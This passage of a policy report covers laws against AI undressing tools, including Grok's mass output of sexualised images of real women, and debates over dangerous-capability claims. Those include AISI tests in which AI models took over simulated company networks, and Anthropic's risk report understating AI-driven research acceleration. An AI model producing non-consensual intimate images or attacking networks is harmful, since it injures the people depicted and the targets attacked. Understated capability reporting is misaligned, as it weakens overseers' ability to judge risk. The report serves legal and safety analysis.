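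Congress took another six years to act. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made publishing such pictures a federal crime, on 19 May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. If the picture shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it, so a publisher who meant no harm is no longer automatically excused. But the Act covers a fabricated picture only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one, so it leaves out obvious fakes, which can still humiliate someone. It also leaves out pictures of women in bikinis, because it applies only to nudity and sexual acts.

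Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The FTC enforces this rule. Digital rights groups objected that platforms would delete lawful pictures because they wouldn't have time to check each request. The Act makes this more likely by protecting platforms that remove lawful pictures in good faith and by setting no penalty for false requests. A short deadline is still reasonable, since classmates can copy a picture within minutes, but Congress could have penalized knowingly false requests without weakening the deadline.

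### Making one or asking for one

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create or request a fabricated intimate picture of an adult without their consent. BABL AI's *UK Government Introduces Crackdown on ‘Deepfakes’ Creation* explains that lawmakers dropped a requirement to prove that the maker wanted to cause harm or humiliation, so prosecutors have to show only that the maker acted intentionally and without consent. Creating the picture can bring an unlimited fine, and sharing it can bring up to two years in prison.

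The request offence matters because users of a Telegram bot or a chatbot don't make the picture themselves. The offence is easier to prove when the request is public, as it was on X. Police will rarely learn of a picture that someone makes at home and doesn't share.

Parliament passed the new offences six months before Grok's output surged, although Holder, a partner at the law firm KANGS, presents them as a response to the Grok scandal. The bill received royal assent on 19 June 2025 and the offences came into force on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*. So in early January 2026, when Grok was posting hundreds of thousands of pictures a day, Britain had a suitable law, but it was not yet in force.

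### Lawsuits against sites and advertisers

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. California had no law specifically banning such tools. The city relied on the state's unfair competition law, which lets officials sue a business for breaking other laws, including those on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual pornography. The city later reported that ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked visitors from California.

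Meta sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 to stop it from advertising undressing apps on Facebook and Instagram, after the company had repeatedly gotten such ads past Meta's review system. Even if Meta won, the company would not have to change its software, which could still produce the same pictures for people who found it some other way.

### Google Play's rules on claims

Two rules in Google Play, Google's app store, would each exclude an old-fashioned X-ray app. *Deceptive Behavior* bans apps that claim functions that are "not possible to implement", such as repelling insects, and *Inappropriate Content* bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing". Both rules apply even if the app is labeled a prank.

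The rule on impossible functions protects users from being fooled. The rule on undressing claims is part of a policy against apps that "degrade or objectify people", so it is meant to protect the people in the pictures. This difference became important once the software worked, because an app that truthfully advertises fabricated nudes doesn't break the first rule but still breaks the second.

Neither rule covers a general image editor whose developer says only that it can change a photograph in any way the user describes, because that description is true and doesn't mention undressing. Face-swap apps fall outside both rules for the same reason. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* quotes a typical description, "Want to make your friends laugh?" Most of the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested could make fabricated nudes, and 16 more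 blocked only some of the researchers' attempts.

Google also bans hidden features, which helps against an app with a secret undressing mode but not against a face-swap app. The ordinary function of a face-swap app is to put one person's face on another person's body, and the user can choose a naked body.

Google Play's *AI-Generated Content* policy has a capability-based rule that covers these apps. Developers must prevent their AI from producing forbidden material, whatever the app is called. Google had this rule well before January 2026, when the Tech Transparency Project found dozens of undressing apps in its store, so its problem was partly a lack of testing.

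Apple's rules are less specific, forbidding "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy". They also failed to keep such apps out. When the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's store for "nudify", Grok was the first result after an advertisement for another app that could undress people. Three months later, Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) said that search and advertising in both stores still sometimes led users to such apps.

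Google has since described a stricter approach. In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Aquino (2026) says the company tests apps repeatedly after approving them and has reviewed thousands. Developers must give reviewers access to paid features, where an undressing function might otherwise go unnoticed. Developers should also test indirect requests, such as one for a beach scene where the clothes have vanished.

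Google still acts against apps advertised as "nudifying" even if they lack that ability. This is sensible because anyone can check an advertisement in seconds, while testing an app takes much longer.

### How officials reacted to Grok

In January 2026 Britain's media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations into Grok. Indonesia became the first country to block it. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both companies kept them.

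By January 2026, anyone on X could see the pictures Grok produced, the women in them were complaining publicly, and officials knew which company to contact. Neither a new ability nor a new claim explains why officials responded then. Dedicated sites had offered full nudity for years, and Grok's "Spicy Mode" had drawn much less official attention in August 2025.

The British government announced on 12 January that it would make creating and requesting intimate pictures "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take more active steps against them. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) also set out a ban on undressing tools, which the government had already promised in December, before the surge, in a strategy on violence against women and girls.

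Grok's maker, xAI, has blamed users. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company has begun suing people who allegedly got round Grok's safeguards to make sexual pictures of others. Such lawsuits may deter some abusers, but in January many users got these pictures simply by asking Grok for them.

### The British and Minnesotan bans on tools

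Britain's ban became law on 29 April 2026 as part of the Crime and Policing Act. The section that creates the offence, *Purported intimate image generators*, bans making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as" a generator of purported intimate images. Ministers are bringing the Act into force in stages, and DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reported in July that only some provisions had taken effect.

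The words "for use as" make the ban depend on intent. They fit a site that exists to undress women, but a company that supplies a general image editor can say the tool is for editing images. Another part of the Act may help with that case. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that the Act is set to bring AI chatbots under the rules on illegal content, and that it requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours and prevent them from being uploaded again.

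Minnesota's ban depends much more on what the software can do. Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting a user "nudify" a picture with it, regardless of the owner's purpose. To nudify means to show an intimate part that the original picture did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to the person depicted. The law also bans advertising such a service, and lets the people depicted sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages.

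The law exempts software that requires the user's own "technical skill", defined as substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgement. This presumably protects conventional photo editors, in which a skilled person can paint a nude by hand. It is less clear whether spending an hour refining instructions to an image generator counts as using technical skill.

MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* calls Minnesota's law the first outright state ban on undressing technology, though Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at the operators of undressing services. The Minnesota Senate passed the ban unanimously, and only one House member did not support it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

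xAI sued to block the law on 27 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that on 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether the law was likely to be constitutional. On 2 October an appeals court halted enforcement while xAI appeals, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. Other companies may not be safe in relying on that order. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, but xAI had originally asked the court only to stop the state from enforcing it against xAI.

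### What the EU ban covers

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. After the Grok scandal, lawmakers added a ban on undressing systems to the package. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) dates from 8 July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is no defence. A company may not put a system on the EU market in either of these situations:

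- Making such material is the system's intended purpose, which includes what the provider says in its sales material.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, nobody has to make significant technical changes to get it, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Under the part about foreseeable outcomes, regulators must look at what the system can do, including its design, training and functions. The provider then has a defence if it has adequate safeguards against abuse. The safeguards suggested in the preamble are removing harmful pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abusive users. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes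 or that others report.

Under the preamble, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to make or alter images. A company may therefore train a model that can produce a convincing nude, and does not breach the ban until it puts a system on the market without adequate safeguards. Lawmakers had good reason to allow this, because a model that can draw a naked figure for an anatomy course already has most of the ability it needs to undress a stranger in a photo, and banning that ability would stop a great deal of harmless work. The drawback is that the model can still produce such images if its safeguards fail or someone steals it.

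Testing safeguards against child abuse material requires trying to make the system produce it, which could itself be a crime. The regulation allows such tests where national law provides a defence.

Under the EU ban, material counts as realistic if it credibly reproduces the person's face, voice or body, even in an absurd setting. The word "FAKE" in the corner would probably not exempt a DeepNude picture. In this respect, the EU protects people from humiliation as well as deception, which the American Take It Down Act mostly doesn't.

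However, the ban excludes partly nude pictures that don't show intimate parts or sexual activity. It therefore doesn't cover an ordinary bikini picture of an adult, although Grok's bikini pictures were a major reason for the ban. Minnesota's law may cover more pictures, because its definition of intimate parts, taken from the state's sexual assault law, includes the inner thigh and the buttocks.

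### How the EU ban applies to different products

Suppose a website offers to undress any woman whose photograph a visitor uploads. The ban applies because the sales page shows the site's intended purpose. If the owner renames the site a fashion editor, as spyware sellers reworded their advertisements, it will still fail the foreseeable-outcomes part of the test as long as it produces nudes on request. The owner could stay within the law only by making sure the person in the picture consents. The standard in the regulation is "reliable collection and demonstration of consent", and a box that the user ticks on her behalf would be unlikely to meet it.

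The ban covers only systems that generate or manipulate the material, so it doesn't apply to a scam site that takes payment and delivers nothing. The cheated buyer has to rely on deception law.

A general chatbot has many purposes, so a regulator would have to test it. If plain requests repeatedly produce nudes of real people, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, and the company needs to show adequate safeguards. A single result that nobody can reproduce would not be enough to establish a breach. If the chatbot refuses plain requests but a well-known trick gets around the refusal, the company may still be in breach, because its safeguards must account for foreseeable tricks. Under these rules, the company behind Grok would have been at serious risk of a breach in January for any nudity Grok produced of real people without their consent, but not for the images of people in bikinis.

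A small developer who builds an app on someone else's chatbot is responsible for the app. He would have difficulty claiming that he didn't know what the chatbot could do, since he could have found out with a few minutes of testing.

The European Commission, not a national authority, supervises AI systems built into very large platforms such as X. The European Union expects the Commission to start with the risk assessments and audits these platforms must already produce under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms.

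The ban is hardest to apply to open models, which anyone can download and modify. It covers AI systems, and under the AI Act a model alone is only a component of a system until someone adds something like a user interface. A developer who publishes only the model's files may therefore escape the ban. If the developer also publishes a program for using the model, the ban can apply, and regulators must ask whether undressing someone requires "significant technical modification". Retraining a model to remove its safeguards might count as significant, but users don't need to retrain it if someone else has already published a modified version.

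Someone who publishes a version made for undressing people is easier to pursue legally because the intended purpose is clear, but that person may be anonymous. The original developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. According to the preamble, corrective measures must be reasonable for the way a system was released, including as open source, so the developer may have to do little more than improve the next version.

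The ban on use also has a large gap. It applies to a "deployer" who uses a system to make the forbidden material, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a schoolboy who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate on his own computer, which leaves his case to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making such pictures and then sharing them publicly by June 2027, but it does not require them to punish someone who makes the pictures and doesn't share them.

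### Free speech and vague wording

xAI calls Minnesota's law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". Under the US Constitution, a law that restricts expression because of its content must normally serve a compelling interest and go no further than necessary. Minnesota has a strong interest in preventing sexual abuse, and its supreme court upheld the state's ban on sharing real intimate pictures under this standard in 2020. But that law punished people who exposed someone without consent. The ban on tools also affects people who have wronged nobody.

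| | Minnesota | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| If the person in the picture consents | The ban still applies | The ban does not apply to adults |
| If the provider has good safeguards | The text offers no defence | A general-purpose system is lawful |
| Main exemption | Software that requires the user's technical skill | Development, and edits that expose nothing more |
| Maximum fine | $500,000 for each access, download or use | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
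| Position in early December 2026 | On hold during xAI's appeal | In force |

xAI has a good point about consent, because Minnesota's wording would bar a service from letting a woman make a realistic nude of herself. Legislators could fix this with one sentence and still protect everyone who had not agreed to the picture.

Because the law has no defence for good safeguards, companies that have them could also face very large penalties. A chatbot that blocked 99.9% of a million attempts to undress people would still produce 1,000 pictures, with a maximum penalty of $500 million. A court might read the word "allow" as excluding pictures that the company had tried hard to prevent, but that exception isn't in the law's text. A company facing that risk might refuse all edits to pictures of people, including harmless ones. But 1,000 pictures could mean 1,000 victims, and a company that earns money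 from a risky feature can reasonably be expected to pay for some of the damage.

The European Union answers the free-speech objection in the preamble to its ban, saying the ban is narrow because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, exempts pictures made with consent, and requires only reasonable measures from providers of general systems. This is largely convincing, though the ban has no exception for satire. An artist who wants a photorealistic picture of a naked politician might not find a lawful service that will make it, but the loss is small because the artist can still make the same point with a cartoon.

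The EU's wording is easier to criticize as vague. A provider can't tell from the text how many successful attempts make an outcome "reproducible", or how rare the pictures must be before safeguards are "adequate". A company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover should be able to find out in advance what regulators will test. There is some force in the usual replies that product-safety law has long relied on such words, and that a fixed number would soon be out of date or encourage companies to do the minimum. The Commission could instead publish a testing method with a range of plain and indirect requests, keep some of the requests secret, and update the method as models change. Minnesota's exemption for technical skill is harder to fix this way because it depends on how much skill each user applied.

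### The first day of the EU ban

On the afternoon of 2 December, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still available in the EU, according to research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only site that seemed to have closed was governed by Estonian law.

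Lena Schilling, an Austrian member who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the sites' owners had known the date since July, which gave those who meant to obey four months to do so. The one closure suggests that the ban works best on businesses that a European authority can easily reach. The Clearview AI case shows that a fine may achieve little against a company with no European office, and the owners of undressing sites are often harder to find than Clearview.

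The Commission has therefore also turned to companies it can reach, sending Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of undressing tools. If app stores, advertising networks and payment companies refuse to deal with these sites, the sites will lose customers even if no regulator ever identifies their owners. Ireland could play a large part, because Google and Meta have their European headquarters there, but its AI Office is only five months old.

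### Seven years after DeepNude, eleven months after Grok

| Starting point | Until the EU adopted the ban (8 July 2026) | Until the ban applied (2 December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Motherboard's report on DeepNude, late June 2019 | 7 years | 7 years and 5 months |
| Musk's bikini picture and the surge on Grok, 31 December 2025 | Just over 6 months | 11 months |

Lawmakers could have acted in 2019 if the capability alone had been enough to prompt them. They had another opportunity when they wrote the AI Act, which became law in 2024. By then, girls in Almendralejo had found fabricated nudes of themselves circulating at school, and undressing sites were getting tens of millions of visits a month. The Act required people to label many deepfakes but didn't ban undressing tools. DeepNude's developer may also have unintentionally delayed a ban by withdrawing the program before any legislature could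 debate it.

The European Union justifies the ban by citing the "deployment and widespread use" of these systems, which is consistent with lawmakers reacting to the scale of use. The Grok scandal also gave them a famous company to regulate, and journalists could find the pictures on a public website. Schoolgirls whose classmates shared such pictures in 2023 had suffered much the same harm, but usually with far less publicity.

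But the lawmakers who acted in 2026 built on years of earlier effort, so the two periods are not a fair measure of how fast lawmakers can work. Britain had already promised its ban, and San Francisco had already sued. The EU was already discussing a suitable bill, without which its ban would probably have taken longer.

Minnesota is a closer comparison, because its legislators considered similar bans before and after the scandal. FOX 9's *Nudification deepfake tech could be banned in MN under new proposed bill* reports that the earlier ban failed after legislators put it in a large package of public safety measures. The later one passed on its own with almost no opposition. Being part of a package may explain some of the difference, but the software could already undress people when the first ban failed.

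## Claims of danger and late-discovered abilities in general AI models

Sellers of undressing apps often leave the app's main attraction out of its description. Some developers of general AI models have instead announced that a new model was too dangerous to release. Such a warning also signals to customers and investors that the model is powerful, so it can be hard to distinguish from advertising.

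### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on eight million web pages. It could continue almost any opening passage for a page or more. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse, so it published only a much smaller version. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

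The announcement also described the model's faults. GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and it produced reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar subjects such as Brexit. Much of the coverage was less careful. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, described a flurry of articles about research becoming "too dangerous to release".

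KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discusses accusations that OpenAI wanted publicity. EFF, the digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. By contrast, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that developers should consider misuse before they publish.

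OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By August, the company knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, so withholding it delayed access by a few months at most.

When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but the company had found no cases of it. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The second-largest version scored 6.72 and the full one 6.91, and OpenAI gave this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

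OpenAI could report only on the smaller versions of GPT-2, the only ones the public had used, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. There was already some reason for concern. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a Medicaid proposal and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments on the proposal, and people he tested could not tell them from genuine ones. He told the officials and withdrew the comments.

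Nobody seems to have traced a large disinformation campaign to GPT-2 after its full release. OpenAI was therefore too worried about this model, but the misuses it listed became practical with much better later models. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI laboratory, told MIT Technology Review that he approved of the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that researchers would need examples of how to handle high-stakes work and had to start creating them.

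### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

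Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

These claims were easier to check than OpenAI's had been. Anthropic described several flaws that had already been repaired. For many others, it published a hash, a short code calculated from a document. Once it published the document, anyone would be able to recalculate the code and confirm that the company had the details in April. Until then, outsiders had to trust Anthropic about most of the flaws, because 99% were still unrepaired, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*.

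Many experts were unimpressed by Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, argued that Anthropic had tested the model with a protection called sandboxing turned off, that freely available models could do some of the same work if someone simplified the task, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, noted that Anthropic had already credited its earlier model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 security flaws. On one security benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos scored 83.1%.

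That improvement is larger than it looks, because the share of failed tasks fell by half. The software developer Simon Willison was more sympathetic, writing in the title of his post that restricting the model "sounds necessary to me".

### The UK institute's first tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had early access to Mythos and reports the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also gave it a simulated company network to take over, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

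Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Marcus could fairly call that increase incremental, but an attacker who wants the whole network gains little from stopping halfway. A steady improvement in the average can therefore look like a sudden jump in successful attacks.

The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say how the model would perform against good defences.

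The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a level similar to that of Mythos, and that AISI considered hacking ability a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. This supports the sceptics' view that Mythos was not unique, but it also makes the warning more serious, because withholding one model protects software only briefly if every leading developer is about to have the same ability.

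### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI then built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that an unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

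| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Small and weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Hardened, no planted weakness | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Hardened, no planted weakness | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Hardened, no planted weakness | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Completing all 12 runs is enough to show that the model did not succeed by luck, since a model that succeeded three-quarters of the time would complete all 12 only about 3% of the time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

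The test conditions again favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result does not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-guarded company. But the failure of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests the network was not simply easy. Safeguards also would not restrain someone who stole the model or built an equally capable one without them.

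*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the testers at AISI had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer". The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Under OpenAI's capability-based safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's warning before Astra's release was, if anything, cautious. It said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it responded by testing its safeguards more heavily.

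### False AI claims to investors and customers

Authorities have mostly pursued a more ordinary kind of exaggeration, in which companies claim that AI does useful work it doesn't do. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its first such cases, against two investment advisers. That September the FTC announced five cases together as Operation AI Comply. Three concerned schemes that promised buyers an income from online shops supposedly run or improved by AI.

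| Authority and date | Company | Claim | What the authority alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, March 2024 | Delphia | Its AI used clients' own data to choose investments | It had never used the data this way | $225,000 penalty |
| SEC, March 2024 | Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| FTC, September 2024 | DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It had not tested whether this was true | $193,000 payment |
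| FTC, January 2025 | accessiBe | Its AI could make any website accessible to disabled people | It often failed to do so | $1 million payment |
| FTC, April 2025 | Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | Ban on unsupported claims |
| FTC, August 2025 | Air AI | Its software could replace sales staff | It often could not do basic tasks, and some buyers lost up to $250,000 | Lawsuit |

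In June 2024 the SEC also charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment company, with raising at least $21 million by lying about its customers and its use of AI. The agency's head of enforcement called the case "an old school fraud using new school buzzwords". The FTC's later cases included actions against the scanner company Evolv in 2024 and against CMG in 2026 over its supposed listening service.

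These cases were fairly easy to bring because they did not depend on how capable AI is in general. Delphia's own records, for example, could show whether it had used its clients' data. As with fake X-ray cameras, the law served the victims who had paid. Workado's detector could also have led teachers who trusted it to accuse honest students of cheating, but the order provided no remedy for those students.

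Deception law is poorly suited to companies that exaggerate how dangerous their models are. A customer who pays for a model advertised as dangerous and gets a very good one has little to complain about. An investor might have a better claim if a company invented the danger to raise its share price, but none of these cases involved that.

### How tests miss what a model can do

Testers can underestimate a general model because they have to find its abilities by prompting it, and a poorly chosen prompt can miss them. The makers of GPT-2 found that adding "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read) after an article made the model attempt a summary, though nobody had trained it specifically to summarise. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, which raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% without any change to the model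 itself. A regulator who had tested it with only the plain questions would have underestimated how well it could solve the problems when a user added those five words.

Testers may also stop too early to see all that a model can do. Mythos was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and AISI expected it to do better with more. According to The Decoder, AISI cautioned that it might have slightly underestimated freely available models because it had not tuned its tests to them.

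Repeated attempts matter too. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose the model succeeds 1% of the time. A tester who runs it five times has a 95% chance of seeing no success and may conclude that the model lacks the ability. An attacker who runs it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This difference matters most where failed attempts take little effort or money and nobody notices them.

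A narrow test can understate or overstate a model's abilities. Mythos first failed AISI's test on a simulated industrial control system, but it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the result was weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. A later version passed in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A model that does well on short, well-defined exercises may also fail at long jobs in which nobody has defined success.

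A test also stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, because it then shows only the minimum they can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Forecasts have underestimated how quickly AI cyber capabilities improve. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February it had revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised trend.

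### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

A model's maker usually knows the most about it, but also chooses what to tell the public. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research beyond what people could manage. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its own research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

METR, a California non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, later saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

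The public statement was consistent with that estimate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers the wrong impression. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and even a small understatement can matter near a threshold that a decision depends on.

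The report's evidence was also weaker than before. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research were no longer informative because the models did too well on them. The report also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the company's safety filters.

METR then estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. These answers are poor evidence of the company's overall speed, because staff may write an experiment in minutes but still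 wait days for computers.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redaction also means the public learned of the understatement only because Anthropic had chosen to give METR access.

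### Computing power and revenue as stand-ins

Because abilities are hard to measure, legislators have looked for something easier to count. One candidate is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. For most language models this is approximately

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 500 billion parameters that learned from 34 trillion tokens would need about 10²⁶ operations, or 1 followed by 26 zeros.

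| Law | Computing threshold | Revenue threshold | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | None | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |

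The EU uses computing power as evidence of capability. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that define systemic risk, but its provider can try to show that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power after considering its abilities and number of users. In California and New York, a model below the threshold is outside the law however capable it is.

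GPT-2 would have fallen outside all three laws. Its 40 gigabytes of training text contained very roughly 10 billion tokens. Even training on all of it 100 times would have taken about 9 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. Its exclusion seems right, given how little harm it did.

But the same threshold will catch fewer capable models as developers learn to get more ability from each operation. They can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, or let a finished model work on a problem for longer, which is how Mythos kept improving in AISI's test. None of this extra computation counts toward the training total. Because the thresholds only separate models above them from models below, a law can impose the same duties on a model that fails every attempt at a hardened network and on one that always succeeds.

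Revenue is a worse guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, or a company that gives its models away, can have a very capable model and little income. The Decoder reports that freely available models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months in AISI's network test. Running a test with one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Opus models. The revenue test is also meant to spare small companies the expense of compliance. California still places some duties on smaller developers that pass the computing threshold, including reporting critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

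Developers know roughly how many operations training will take before it starts, and they cannot lower that number by understating the model's abilities in their marketing. A capability test can come too late, because staff may already be using the model. Regulators should use computing power to decide which models need thorough testing, then use the test results to determine the stricter duties. They could also require testing of a cheaper model once independent evaluators had shown that it matched one already covered.

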